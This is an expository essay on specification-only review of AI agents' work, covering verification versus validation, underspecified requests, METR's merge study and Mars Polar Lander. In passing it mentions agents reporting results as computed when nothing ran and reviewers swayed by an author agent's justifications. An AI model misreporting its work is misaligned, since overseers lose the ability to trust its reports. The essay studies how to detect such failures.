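# Underspecified tasks and the limits of specification-only review of agent work

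## How specification-only review of agent work is set up

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a Python interpreter. Agents write software, analyse data and draft reports, often unsupervised for long stretches. Someone then has to decide whether the finished work is acceptable, and some teams give part of that decision to a second agent. In specification-only review, the second agent receives the written task description and the finished result, but not the conversation in which the user and the first agent worked out what to build.

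### Who sees what

The user describes what they want, partly in a written request and partly in the exchange that follows. The *author agent* reads the request, asks questions, tries different approaches, drops some of them and delivers a result. The *specification-only reviewer* compares the result with the request and returns a verdict, usually with a list of findings that go back to the author agent for another attempt.

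| | Written specification | Conversation | Author agent's reasoning and failed attempts | Result | User's unspoken wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | yes | yes | in part | yes | yes |
| Author agent | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Specification-only reviewer | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The *specification* is the written statement of the task that the reviewer receives. It consists of the request, the requirements and any acceptance criteria (conditions the result has to meet), and it can be a formal document or a single sentence. *Intent* is what the user wants and would accept, whether or not anyone wrote it down. There is a *gap* wherever the specification does not determine what the user would accept.

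The user's intent also determines what counts as a reviewer's mistake. A *false rejection* is rejecting work that the user would have accepted, and a *false acceptance* is approving work that the user would not have accepted. A reviewer can read the specification correctly and still make either error, because checking a result against the text (verification) differs from checking it against what the user wants (validation). Some papers call these errors false negatives and false positives, respectively, but the labels swap when a paper counts reported defects rather than approvals as positives.

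### Why designers withhold the conversation

The conversation contains the author agent's justifications for its work, such as why it chose one approach over another, why an edge case does not matter, or why a test failed because the test itself was wrong. A language model generates each new statement from the text already in its context, so a model that reviews its own work in the same session does so with those justifications included. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, when prior choices remain in context, "agreement is the easy continuation". A fresh reviewer that has never read the justifications cannot be swayed by them. It is useful because it has no earlier approval in its context, though the slides add that it is not automatically smarter.

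Anthropic gives the same reason in its guide to Claude Code, its coding agent. The company recommends using a subagent (a helper with a separate context) as the reviewer and giving it only the diff (the list of changed lines) and the user's criteria.

*GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that program game rules, includes the instructions for an agent that reviews proposed test tasks. The reviewer may not read the reasoning sections of the blueprint or the construction notes. It must also rerun every measurement itself, because figures reported by the construction side had disagreed with measured ones more than once. The reviewer only recommends a grade, and a human makes the decision.

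There is also a practical reason to withhold the session's history from the reviewer. A widely copied review instruction, reposted in Agent Skills' *Requesting Code Review*, is to give the reviewer selected context and never the history, partly to keep the reviewer focused on the work product and partly to preserve the author agent's own context. According to Anthropic's guide, models perform worse as their context fills up, so a long transcript would impair the reviewer's performance even if every word in it were honest.

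The benefit of this separation is less certain than its popularity suggests. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and compared four ways of having a model look for them. The score was F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A reviewer in a fresh session scored 28.6%, clearly above the 21.7% for a second review in the original session. Its lead over a single review in the original session (27.1%) was not significant (p = 0.26), and its lead over a subagent that knew the context (23.8%) narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The paper's first version had claimed a lead over those two as well, based on the first of three runs.

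*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a later paper that reuses the data, reports that Song's fresh reviewer received only the artifact. Compared with the same-session reviewer, it lacked both the request and the conversation, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how a reviewer performs with the written request but without the conversation. All the scores are also low, whatever the reviewer could see. The argument for withholding the conversation rests mostly on the mechanism and on practitioners' experience, with modest experimental support.

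Keeping the drafting conversation out of the reviewer's context takes some care. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that a carelessly launched reviewer may be a fork, which is not independent of the session that spawned it. It recommends checking the reviewer's opening output to confirm that its context does not include the drafting conversation, and giving it only the draft, the ledger and the source files.

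A reviewer can also receive too little input. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) covers cases where anywhere from a single character to 99% of the input is missing, yet the reviewer still returns a plausible clean verdict. Under the paper's rules, such a verdict does not count as a valid review.

Anthropic also documents a reviewer that is not limited to the specification. It rereads the agent's recent responses, the approved plan and the execution record, and checks whether the agent's claims match what ran. It can catch a result reported as computed when nothing ran, which is hard to see from the result alone. Whether a specification-only reviewer should receive more than the specification depends on how the gaps it reports should be settled.

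### Three working systems

In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents to search simulated particle-collider data for signs of new physics. The user submits one prompt at the start and cannot be consulted afterwards. A *researcher* agent runs the project and keeps its memory throughout. When it needs a program, it sends a task description to a *coder* agent, which writes the program in Python. Code that passes an automatic check for syntax and style then goes to a *code reviewer*.

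Each review uses a new instance of the code reviewer with a clean context. The reviewer compares the code with the task description and the general requirements that the researcher provided, then tells the coder whether the code meets them and gives detailed feedback. The coder can then revise the program or return it to the researcher with a note on how to use it and where it departs from the request.

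Here the specification comes from another agent. The code reviewer sees only the researcher's restatement of the physicists' prompt, so anything the researcher misread or left out is missing from the text the reviewer checks against. The team's *logic reviewer* also starts fresh, but the researcher gives it a statement of the goal, the steps taken and the researcher's own interpretation. Unlike the code reviewer, it therefore reads the researcher's account of the work, though not the history behind it.

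In one run, a serious flaw survived this process. The coder, using GPT-4.1, included a label in the training features that identified which dataset each event came from. The classifier therefore separated the two datasets perfectly, and the reported signal share was close to 100%, when the true figure was 0.6%. The researcher noticed that the result was highly unlikely but misidentified the cause, and the same mistake appeared in a rerun. Since the setup routes code through the reviewer, either the reviewer let the program pass or the coder delivered it over an objection, both of which the design permits.

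The second system is *spec-reviewer*, a published prompt for software teams. It belongs to the GitHub repository serpro69/claude-toolbox, which dates from October 2025 according to Ecosyste.ms' *claude-toolbox*. The *Overview* on the project's own site describes it as a collection of tools for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The reviewer receives the paths to a design document, an implementation plan and a task list, a note of which tasks are in scope, and read access to the source files. According to the prompt, it does not have the conversation history of the implementation session, the debugging and false starts, or the alternatives that the author agent considered and dropped. The stated purpose is to prevent "authorship bias".

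Every finding must have one of six labels. Four matter most here: a missing implementation (the specification describes something that the code lacks), an extra implementation (the code does something that the specification never mentions), a deviation (the code does something differently from how the specification describes it) and an ambiguous specification. The prompt's example of an ambiguous specification is "Support pagination", without specifying which of two common methods to use.

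Before judging, the reviewer searches a project knowledge base for recorded design decisions that might explain a departure from the documents. This is the one deliberate exception to its isolation, and the reviewer still cannot see decisions that exist only in the chat.

Anthropic sells a version of the same arrangement for agents that run on its servers. The company's *Define outcomes* explains that the customer writes a rubric (a list of criteria for the finished work) and the platform supplies a grader in a separate context window. Anthropic's announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, gives the usual reason for the separation, which is to keep the agent's reasoning from influencing the grader.

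In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) describe a run in which a writer agent drafted a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The writer's task asked only for "named-operator economics", but the grader's rubric required a net profit or loss from the operator's latest annual or quarterly report, cited to the filing with the US securities regulator. The grader rejected the first draft, which cited a news article for the figure, and the second, which cited a press release that the company had filed with the regulator. The third passed. Nowicki and Bhat observe that the task alone would have allowed both rejected citations. The brief had to meet a stricter standard because a person had written one into the rubric.

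Advice on instructing such reviewers addresses both false acceptance and false rejection. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader approves everything by default, and they recommend criteria that force it to produce evidence. Anthropic's Claude Code guide warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and it advises limiting findings to those that affect correctness or the stated requirements. Both remedies send the reviewer back to the written text, which helps only as far as the text matches what the user wants.

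### An invented example: the order export

Suppose, as an invented case, that the owner of an online shop asks an author agent for a new feature. The written request is one sentence: "Export all of a customer's orders as CSV, with date, amount and status." (CSV is a plain-text format for tables.) That sentence is the whole specification, and it leaves several things open or wrong:

- **Cancelled orders.** In conversation the author agent asks whether to include them, and the user agrees to leave them out. Nobody changes the written request.
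- **The date.** It could mean the day the customer placed the order or the day the shop shipped it.
- **The time zone.** The request does not mention one, although an order placed near midnight can fall on either of two days.
- **The file name.** Any reasonable name will do, and the user does not care which.
- **The period.** The user wants only the last two years, but has never said so to anyone.

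The author agent writes the export to include the order date and orders from every year. It picks a time zone and a file name and, as agreed, filters out cancelled orders. The reviewer receives the sentence and the code. Suppose the reviewer runs the export for a test customer with twelve orders, two of them cancelled, and gets ten rows.

The request contains the word "all" and asks for a status column, where a reader would expect to find "cancelled" among the values. Both make the filter look like a bug, and nothing available to the reviewer suggests otherwise. The reviewer accepts the orders from five years ago because "all" covers them, although they are the one thing in the file that the user would have wanted changed.

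The reviewer would likely report that cancelled orders are missing, which is correct according to the specification's text but misjudges what the user wants. Under the labels of *spec-reviewer*, this would probably count as a missing implementation or a deviation. Open Skill Index's *Claude-toolbox review-spec* describes an isolated mode in which the main session adds what it knows about the author's reasons to each finding after the reviewer has finished. Deviations get detailed notes and missing implementations get only brief ones, so depending on the label, the agreement with the user might be explained fully or in a few words.

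## Verification and validation

In the order-export example, the reviewer's complaint about cancelled orders is correct according to the written sentence but misjudges what the user wanted. Software engineers gave these two kinds of judgement separate names, verification and validation, decades before AI agents existed, although the official definitions are less clear-cut than the names suggest.

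### Two questions and several definitions

Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the aerospace company TRW, gave the distinction between verification and validation its best-known form in a 1984 article. *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of course slides from the University of California, Irvine, summarizes it in two questions: "Am I building the product right?" for verification, and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

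The slides also reproduce the article's formal definitions, which don't quite match the questions. Verification determines whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation evaluates the software at the end of development to ensure it complies with the software requirements. Neither definition mentions the user, and only the questions allow for the possibility that the requirements are wrong. Read literally, these definitions mean that a reviewer that compares a finished program with the written request is validating it, because the request contains the requirements.

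Boehm (1979) argued in *Software Engineering* that engineers are responsible for more than turning an arbitrary set of specifications into a correct program. They also have to help develop an appropriate specification and make sure that the software is useful to people. His example was an order-processing project whose programmers did excellent structured programming but spent too little effort defining what the system was for. The resulting system was slower, more error-prone and more frustrating than the clumsy manual process it replaced.

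He also doubted that anyone could solve the problem by settling the requirements in advance. At IBM's Santa Teresa software organisation, the average project's requirements changed by 25% during development. Correcting the product after delivery was also hard, because users quickly build habits around a bad system and then resist changing them.

Other fields define verification and validation differently. A committee of the US National Academies defined verification as proving that software matches its specification, and validation as proving that the system meets its operational goals. US rules for medical devices make a similar distinction, with validation covering the needs of the intended users and the environment in which they will use the device. People who build simulations verify that the program implements the developer's conceptual model, then validate the model against the real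 world. Armstrong (2011), in a talk to systems engineers titled *Validation*, complained that the term was losing its distinct meaning. One of his slides pairs "Did you test the right things?" with a definition of validation as compliance with an original requirement, which is much closer to verification.

The wider sense of validation is more useful for agent work. Verification checks that the result meets the specification, while validation checks that both the result and the specification serve the user's intent. A team that uses the narrow sense can truthfully report that a reviewer "validated" an export that the user would reject.

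### Whether reviewers examine the requirements too

In conventional engineering, the people who check a system also check its requirements. IEEE Standard 1012 (IEEE, 2004) describes verification and validation as processes that determine whether development products conform to their requirements and whether the software satisfies its intended use. IEEE's 1990 glossary of software terms went further by including in its definition whether the requirements are complete and correct.

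In its software handbook, NASA likewise expects requirements to be testable, to meet the needs of the system and the expectations of its customers and users, to hold up under normal and abnormal operating conditions, and to introduce no unintended features. NASA describes validation as evaluating documents and other artifacts to ensure that they define the right behaviours, and wants this done before the main planning and building begin.

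In independent verification and validation, people outside the development team check the system. NASA has had a program for this since 1993. In the space industry's version, the independent team plans its work, decides which parts of the system are most critical, and then checks the requirements for completeness, correctness and testability before it checks the design and code. The team is supposed to be independent technically, managerially and financially. This means that it reaches its own understanding of the problem, chooses what to examine, and does not depend on the developers for its budget.

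Specification-only review gives the reviewer its own context but lacks most other features of independent verification and validation. The same user usually launches both the reviewer and the agent whose work it checks, often on the same underlying model, and someone else has already decided what the reviewer will examine. More importantly, the reviewer receives the requirements as the standard to judge by and isn't asked whether they are any good, unless its instructions include a label such as *spec-reviewer*'s "ambiguous specification".

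A reviewer could find some problems from the specification's text alone, such as requirements that contradict each other or phrases too vague to test, like "appropriate response", which Boehm's students kept finding in specifications. But the text can't show whether the requirements meet the user's needs. Two users who want different things can write the same sentence, and even a skilled reviewer can't tell from that sentence which of those things the user wants.

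The older practice also covers requirements that turn out to be wrong. Under a US federal standard on verification and validation plans, published by NIST, the national standards institute, teams repeat the affected checks if they discover errors in either the inputs or the outputs of those checks. The specification is one of the inputs, so an approval of the order export would lapse once somebody corrected the request, even if nobody had touched the code.

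### How a correct program can still be wrong

A sample table for a train controller in the UC Irvine slides accidentally illustrates the problem. One requirement is that the doors open when the train is stopped, and the success criterion is that they open when ground speed equals zero. In another row, the doors lock once the train reaches one mile per hour.

Those rows don't settle what the doors do between zero and one mile per hour, a problem a careful reader can find without knowing anything about trains. The more dangerous problem is that trains also stop in tunnels, where a controller could open the doors beside a live rail and still pass the test as written.

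Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, supplies a way to describe what has gone wrong. They distinguish three kinds of statement:

- **R, the requirement**, describes what people want to be true in the world. Passengers can get off at platforms and can't fall onto the track.
- **S, the specification**, describes how the machine must behave where it meets the world. The doors open at zero speed.
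- **K, the domain knowledge**, describes how the world behaves regardless of the machine. Here the specification relies on the assumption that trains stop only at platforms.

The specification is adequate if, together with true statements about the world, it guarantees the requirement:

S, K ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. In the train example, R follows from S and the assumption about platforms, but that assumption is false, so passengers fall onto the track even though the argument is valid.

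"Requirement" has two meanings here. Zave and Jackson use it for the desired state of the world, which is close to the user's intent. In most software projects, a requirement is a line in a document, which usually belongs under S.

Verification checks whether the program satisfies the specification S. Validation checks whether the domain assumptions K are true, whether the requirements R follow from S and K, and whether R is what the user wants. A program can satisfy S even if any of these validation checks fails.

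The order export can fail in several ways. Suppose that the author agent had followed the sentence literally and exported all twelve of the test customer's orders, from every year, with each order's date in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The program would satisfy the specification. To satisfy the user as well, it would need some help from the world:

| Point | Written request | What would have to be true for the user to be satisfied | Is it true? |
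|---|---|---|---|
| Period | "all of a customer's orders" | The customer has no orders older than two years | No, some are five years old |
| Cancelled orders | "all of a customer's orders" | The customer has never cancelled an order | No, two of the twelve are cancelled |
| Day of the order | "date" | The shop counts its days in UTC | Not for a shop in Berlin, where an order placed at 00:30 in July would appear under the previous day |

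If the shop had opened last year, the same request and the same program would have been fine, because the missing time limit would not have excluded any records. Reading the specification more closely therefore can't settle whether it is adequate, since that depends partly on facts about the shop, its customers and its database that the request does not contain.

A language model has some general knowledge about things like time zones and trains that stop in tunnels, so a good reviewer might well ask which time zone the shop uses. It can't determine the answer unless the code or another file records it. General knowledge about online shops wouldn't lead a reviewer to suspect that this user had a two-year limit in mind.

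In the version that the author agent delivered, the filter on cancelled orders violates S but satisfies that part of R. A reviewer that treats S as the user's full intent will ask the author agent to remove a filter that works.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent to the planet's surface on 3 December 1999. The lander could not send data during the descent, so investigators had very little evidence. A special review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported in March 2000 that the most probable cause was a premature shutdown of the descent engines.

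Each of the lander's three legs carried a sensor that signalled contact with the ground, and the flight software was meant to cut the engines when it received that signal. The legs unfolded much earlier, while the lander was still on its parachute. Tests of the leg mechanism had shown that the jolt of unfolding could make a sensor briefly signal contact.

The system-level requirements contained a rule that should have dealt with the false signals from the unfolding legs. The software was to start sampling the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, which kept the processor load steady, but it was not to use the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface. The rule included neither the reason for the wait nor any mention of the false signals.

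The requirements that reached the programmers included the sampling and the rule that two consecutive readings from a sensor meant touchdown, but omitted the ban on using earlier readings. The resulting program could record a false touchdown when the legs unfolded, store it, and act on it once the touchdown logic became active at about 40 metres. With its engines off from that height, the lander would have hit the ground at roughly 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

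Testing missed the problem partly through bad luck. The project ran a test that included both the unfolding legs and the software, but someone had wired the sensors incorrectly, so no false signal got through. After correcting the wiring, the team repeated the touchdown part of the test but not the leg deployment. Tests based on the software requirements alone would not have helped much, because those requirements gave testers no reason to simulate a signal from high above the surface.

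The software flaw was real, and the false signals had appeared in tests, but the board could not prove that the flaw destroyed the lander. That conclusion is a strong inference, and the board also considered other plausible failures, including a landing site too rough to survive.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the program relied on false domain knowledge, that a sensor signals contact only when its leg is on the ground. A reviewer who compared the code only with the software requirements would probably have passed it. A reviewer who also had the system-level document could have noticed that the 12-metre rule was missing from the software requirements. Under Boehm's formal definitions, that comparison is still verification, because it checks the product of one phase against the requirements of the previous phase, but the reviewer needs both documents to make it.

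The code reviewer in *Agents of Discovery* is in the same position, since it never sees the physicists' prompt. Giving it that prompt would be easy and would help it catch conditions that the researcher agent dropped, but not conditions that the physicists never wrote down.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of how often agent work passes a fixed check but fails to satisfy the people who have to use or maintain it. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. An agent proposes a code change for each report, and an automated grader runs tests to decide whether the change passes.

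METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written changes. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub much as they would any other contribution, and METR did not tell them which came from a model. They either accepted each change or requested further work and gave their main reason for not accepting it.

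METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports every score as a share of that baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The models' scores from the maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than those from the automated grader, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

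It would be a mistake to read that difference as the size of the gap between specification and intent, because the reasons for rejection are of quite different kinds:

- **Core functionality.** The change does not resolve the reported problem, or it has bugs. This is mostly a plain defect that the tests missed, and a reviewer with the problem report and the code could in principle find it.
- **Breaking other code.** The change solves the problem and damages something else in the project. Few problem reports bother to forbid this, but nobody would call it a matter of taste.
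- **Code quality.** The change is verbose, say, or ignores the project's standards. Here the maintainers are applying expectations that the problem report usually leaves out.

Only the code-quality rejections come close to measuring unstated expectations, and even they are an imperfect measure. Projects often write their standards down in a contributor guide or in the settings of an automatic style checker, so a reviewer that receives only the problem report can miss standards that it might find by reading the rest of the project. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on a proposed change, some of which would have caught style errors before a human looked.

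The mix of reasons for rejection shifted as models improved. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, many more changes passed the tests, but maintainers also flagged more test-passing changes for faulty core functionality. Claude Opus 4 gained little in final acceptance over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its attempts now passed the tests and failed only on code quality. If that pattern has continued, unstated expectations account for a growing share of the remaining objections. The newest model METR tested dates from 2025, so this is a guess about current agents.

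METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study of 18 tasks from two large repositories, reports a similar result. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood. METR (2025) counted a submission as complete only if it was also free of problems such as missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points), but a smaller share of its work was ready to merge.

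Automated graders can also reject valid work. In a small check of changes that had failed the automated grader, METR found that this had happened on one of 27 problem reports. The sample wasn't random, so the rate means little. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a familiar way this happens, in which tests written for one particular change are too strict for other correct solutions.

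There are two reasons not to judge the agents too harshly. They had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers' standard is also less firm than the word "intent" suggests. They rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted, even though they rated those changes, on average, 90% of the way to mergeable. A user asked to validate the same work on different days may therefore give different answers.

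### When the reviewer can see the conversation

A reviewer that can see more does not necessarily validate the work. One example is the record-checking reviewer described earlier, which is part of Claude Science, Anthropic's research product. It can also catch a number that contradicts the file it came from, or a reference whose identifier leads to a different article, but these checks do not validate the work.

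According to Anthropic, the reviewer does not rerun analyses. It can flag a conclusion that doesn't follow from the method used, but it does not assess whether the method was right for the research question.

Suppose a scientist asks whether a drug prolongs life, and the agent compares the average survival time of the patients who died in each group. Many patients are still alive when the study ends, so the comparison leaves out the people the drug may have helped most. The agent calculated the averages correctly from the file and reported them accurately. The reviewer could object if the agent drew too broad a conclusion. But if the agent reported only the difference between the averages, every claim would match the record, and the scientist would still not know whether the drug prolongs life.

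Customers can add their own criteria to this reviewer or create more specialist reviewers, so a laboratory could require a check for patients who are still alive, but only if someone there knows that the check matters and writes it down.

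## Why the written specification limits the reviewer

A specification-only reviewer can read the order-export request correctly, test the code thoroughly and still return a verdict that is wrong for the user. More careful prompting doesn't fix this, because the reviewer doesn't have the fact that would correct the verdict. A human reviewer who received the same documents would have the same problem.

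### The argument

It rests on three premises:

- **Inputs.** The verdict depends only on the specification, the result and the reviewer's background knowledge, which includes what a model learned in training and any project files it can read.
- **Shared wording.** Two users with different intents can write the same specification.
- **Conflicting needs.** The same result can suit one of those users and not the other.

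The reviewer then has the same inputs in both cases, so it has no basis for giving the two users different verdicts, and giving both the same verdict will be wrong for one of them.

Suppose an accountant and a warehouse manager each send the order-export sentence to an agent. The accountant needs the day the customer ordered and the manager needs the day the parcel left, but both wrote "date". Both receive a program that uses the order date. Approving the program is a false acceptance for the manager, and rejecting it is a false rejection for the accountant.

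The premise about inputs is true because the designers deliberately withhold the conversation from the reviewer. A language model may return different verdicts on different runs, but that variation doesn't depend on which user made the request, so it only changes who gets the wrong answer.

Even a tiny task can be described in words that fit two different intentions. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number. Another expects 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed entirely. People also leave out things they know. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which hired annotators had to reproduce complete instructions through a chat interface, but revealed the whole instruction only 34% of the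 time.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, studied how users' conflicting needs affect evaluators' verdicts. For example, an answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that covers antioxidants and alertness may suit most people but not someone with high blood pressure. They collected 1,881 questions that three models agreed needed more context, and used models to generate details about an imagined user. Human and model evaluators then compared pairs of responses with and without those details. The details raised agreement by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among model evaluators and 3 to 5 among humans, and some pairs of models swapped places in the rankings. Because the users were imaginary, the study can't show that the better-informed verdicts were right for any real user, but it suggests that evaluators who don't know a user's circumstances make different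 assumptions about them.

The argument applies only to points on which users who would write the same sentence disagree. An export that crashes or omits the amounts is wrong for both the accountant and the manager, so a reviewer can reject it with confidence. It also holds only if the reviewer must approve or reject the work. If the reviewer can instead report that the specification leaves the point open, it can give both users the same true answer.

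### Accepted and admitted programs

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of programs to describe the problem. The accepted set, U, contains every program that the user would accept. It usually has many members, because users don't care about every detail. For instance, someone who wants a copy of a code repository rarely minds if the program first tries to install a tool that is already installed. The admitted set, ⟦s⟧, contains every program that satisfies the specification s. A program is correct if it belongs to U, but a checker can only test whether it belongs to ⟦s⟧.

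Councilman and colleagues assume that a good description may omit details but does not contradict what the user wants, so that ⟦s⟧ contains the whole of U. If so, a checker that applies the specification correctly never rejects acceptable work, and its only errors are false acceptances. The order export breaks this assumption, because the user agreed to leave out cancelled orders while the request still contains the word "all":

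| Orders in the export | In the accepted set? | In the admitted set? | Verdict based on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year, cancelled orders included | No | Yes | False acceptance |
| Last two years, cancelled orders left out | Yes | No | False rejection |
| Every year, cancelled orders left out (the version delivered) | No | No | Correct rejection for the wrong reason |

For this user the two sets have no program in common, so the author agent can't satisfy both the reviewer and the user. If the agent acts on the finding about cancelled orders, it will produce the export in the top row. The reviewer will approve that version, even though it is further from what the user wants than the version it replaced.

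A specification can also be so weak that almost any program satisfies it. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a formal verifier, a tool that proves that code meets a specification, accepts even the empty specification "ensures true", which rules out nothing. Lahiri gives a less obvious example, a formal specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the output to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

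*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that conventional verification can hardly detect such weaknesses, and Lahiri concludes that only the user can confirm that a specification is correct.

Councilman and colleagues built a verifier called Astrogator for Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. Six language models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and the researchers judged 334 of the programs correct after testing and inspection. Astrogator compared each program with a formal version of the request, which the researchers had written by hand. It accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs and 70 of the 926 incorrect ones. Sixty-one of those 70 could have satisfied the request under extra assumptions that did not hold on the test machines, such as the existence of a particular user account.

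Most of the 61 came from a single task, copying a file from one path to another. In Ansible, such a request can mean copying within the remote machine, from the controlling computer to the remote machine, or from the remote machine to the controlling computer. The researchers meant the first. When they gave the six models a request of this kind, every model copied the file from the controlling computer instead. On the benchmark's version of the task, none of the 60 programs was correct, but Astrogator accepted 49 of them because they would have worked if the source files had held the right contents.

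A reviewer that used one of these models might well have shared the misreading. The researchers suggest that the models followed the default behaviour of Ansible's copy module, and a reviewer could easily take that default to be the natural meaning.

For such cases, Councilman and colleagues propose an operation, p \ s, that lists the choices a program p makes beyond the specification s, so that the user can confirm them. For the delivered order export, the list would include the order date, the time zone and the file name. It would not include the five-year-old orders, because "all" already covers them.

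### The best forced verdict

A reviewer that can't know the user's intent may still guess well. Suppose 70% of the people who would write the order-export sentence mean the order date and 30% mean the shipping date. A reviewer that has to approve or reject does best by approving code that uses the order date and rejecting code that uses the shipping date, and it is right 70% of the time in either case.

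Now suppose that the request leaves two more points open, such as the time zone and whether "amount" includes tax. On each point, 70% of users intend the same reading. The readings are independent of each other, and the user accepts the export only if all three are right. The author agent can't ask, so it sensibly picks the likelier reading each time. The probability that it is right about everything is

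0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

If the reviewer must give a verdict, its best choice is now "reject", which is right 65.7% of the time. But a reviewer that judged the three points separately would approve all three.

The author agent couldn't have made a better choice, since switching to the less likely reading on one point would lower the probability of a fully correct export to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. A reviewer that tries to be right as often as possible will therefore reject all eight possible exports, so sending the work back for another attempt can't help. Clearer requests only increase the number of gaps it takes for this to happen. If 90% of users intend the likelier reading of each point, an export that follows those readings has a 0.53 probability of being fully correct with six gaps, but 0.48 with seven.

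The calculation assumes that gaps are independent and that both kinds of error are equally bad. Real gaps are often related. For example, an accountant who wants the order date may also have predictable views on tax. If the same 70% of users intended all three likely readings, the probability of a correct export would be 0.7 rather than 0.343. If a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection, rejecting is better even with one gap, since the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for approving and 0.7 for rejecting.

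### Background knowledge narrows the readings

One objection is that reviewers know more than the written task tells them. If every other export in the shop's code uses the order date, the probability that this user means the order date might rise from 0.7 to 0.95. With three such ambiguities, the chance that the likely readings are all right becomes 0.857, and the best verdict changes from "reject" to "approve". This large improvement is a good reason to let the reviewer read the project.

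The reviewer still reaches the wrong verdict for the warehouse manager who wants an exception to the convention. In Zave and Jackson's terms, project files can supply some of the missing domain knowledge, but they contain the manager's requirement only if somebody recorded it there.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements they were not given. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and left half of each task's requirements out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather.

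The experiment tested models as authors, but a reviewer also has to guess which requirements the user left out. The 41.1% probably overstates how well a reviewer could infer an individual user's unstated requirements, because the researchers deliberately chose requirements that many people would share. The guesses were also unstable. When a newer model version replaced an older one, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for omitted requirements as for stated ones.

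In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Zietsman, an independent researcher, tested reviewers that had no specification. Zietsman planted bugs that broke the conventions of particular professions and had Claude review each function five times. Claude always objected to an insurance calculation that used a fixed 365-day year, but it never noticed that another function interpolated interest rates in a way that bond markets don't use. In another test with four models, none of 20 reviews caught a violation of a medical coding rule.

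These experiments are small, and Zietsman designed the bugs to test the hypothesis. Still, a mistake in an early version is informative. The comments in the code stated the conventions, so the reviewer could check the code against them. Zietsman had to remove the comments and start again, because a comment that states the convention is itself a specification.

Background knowledge can also exclude acceptable readings. Astrogator rejected 57 correct programs, 39 of them because its model of the system allowed only one value where several would work. In one task it required a repository address ending in ".git", although the address works without the ending.

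Giving the reviewer more material does not remove the limit either. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) argues that retrieving more of a large codebase usually just moves the boundary between what a model has read and what it has to assume. A user's unwritten wishes are harder to recover than missing code, because the code at least exists in a file that a search could find.

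### A stronger model has the same inputs

A stronger model can make better use of the evidence. It may draw on the fact that most shops mean the order date, or pick up a convention in the code that a weaker model missed. But in the example with one gap, 70% is the best that any reviewer, even a perfect reasoner, can achieve with those inputs.

Liu and colleagues separate reasoning errors from disagreements about what to assume. In one of their cases, someone reported that a small function in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, could write past the end of a block of memory because it did not check how much space was left. The developers rejected the report because the code that calls the function checks the space first. Both sides reasoned correctly, but they made different assumptions about the code outside the function.

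The researchers also examined 27 false claims about bugs. The cURL developers had rejected 12, and existing test programs had ruled out the other 15. GPT-5.4 tried to build a complete program in which each claimed bug would occur, using only assumptions it considered reasonable about the missing code. It succeeded for 11 claims, each time with an assumption that was false in the real setting. When the researchers added the missing facts, such as that a function runs only in a single thread, GPT-5.4 could no longer produce any of the 11 bugs.

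Only the input had changed, so that improvement did not come from better reasoning. The researchers knew which facts to add, so the result does not show that a model would have known what to ask for.

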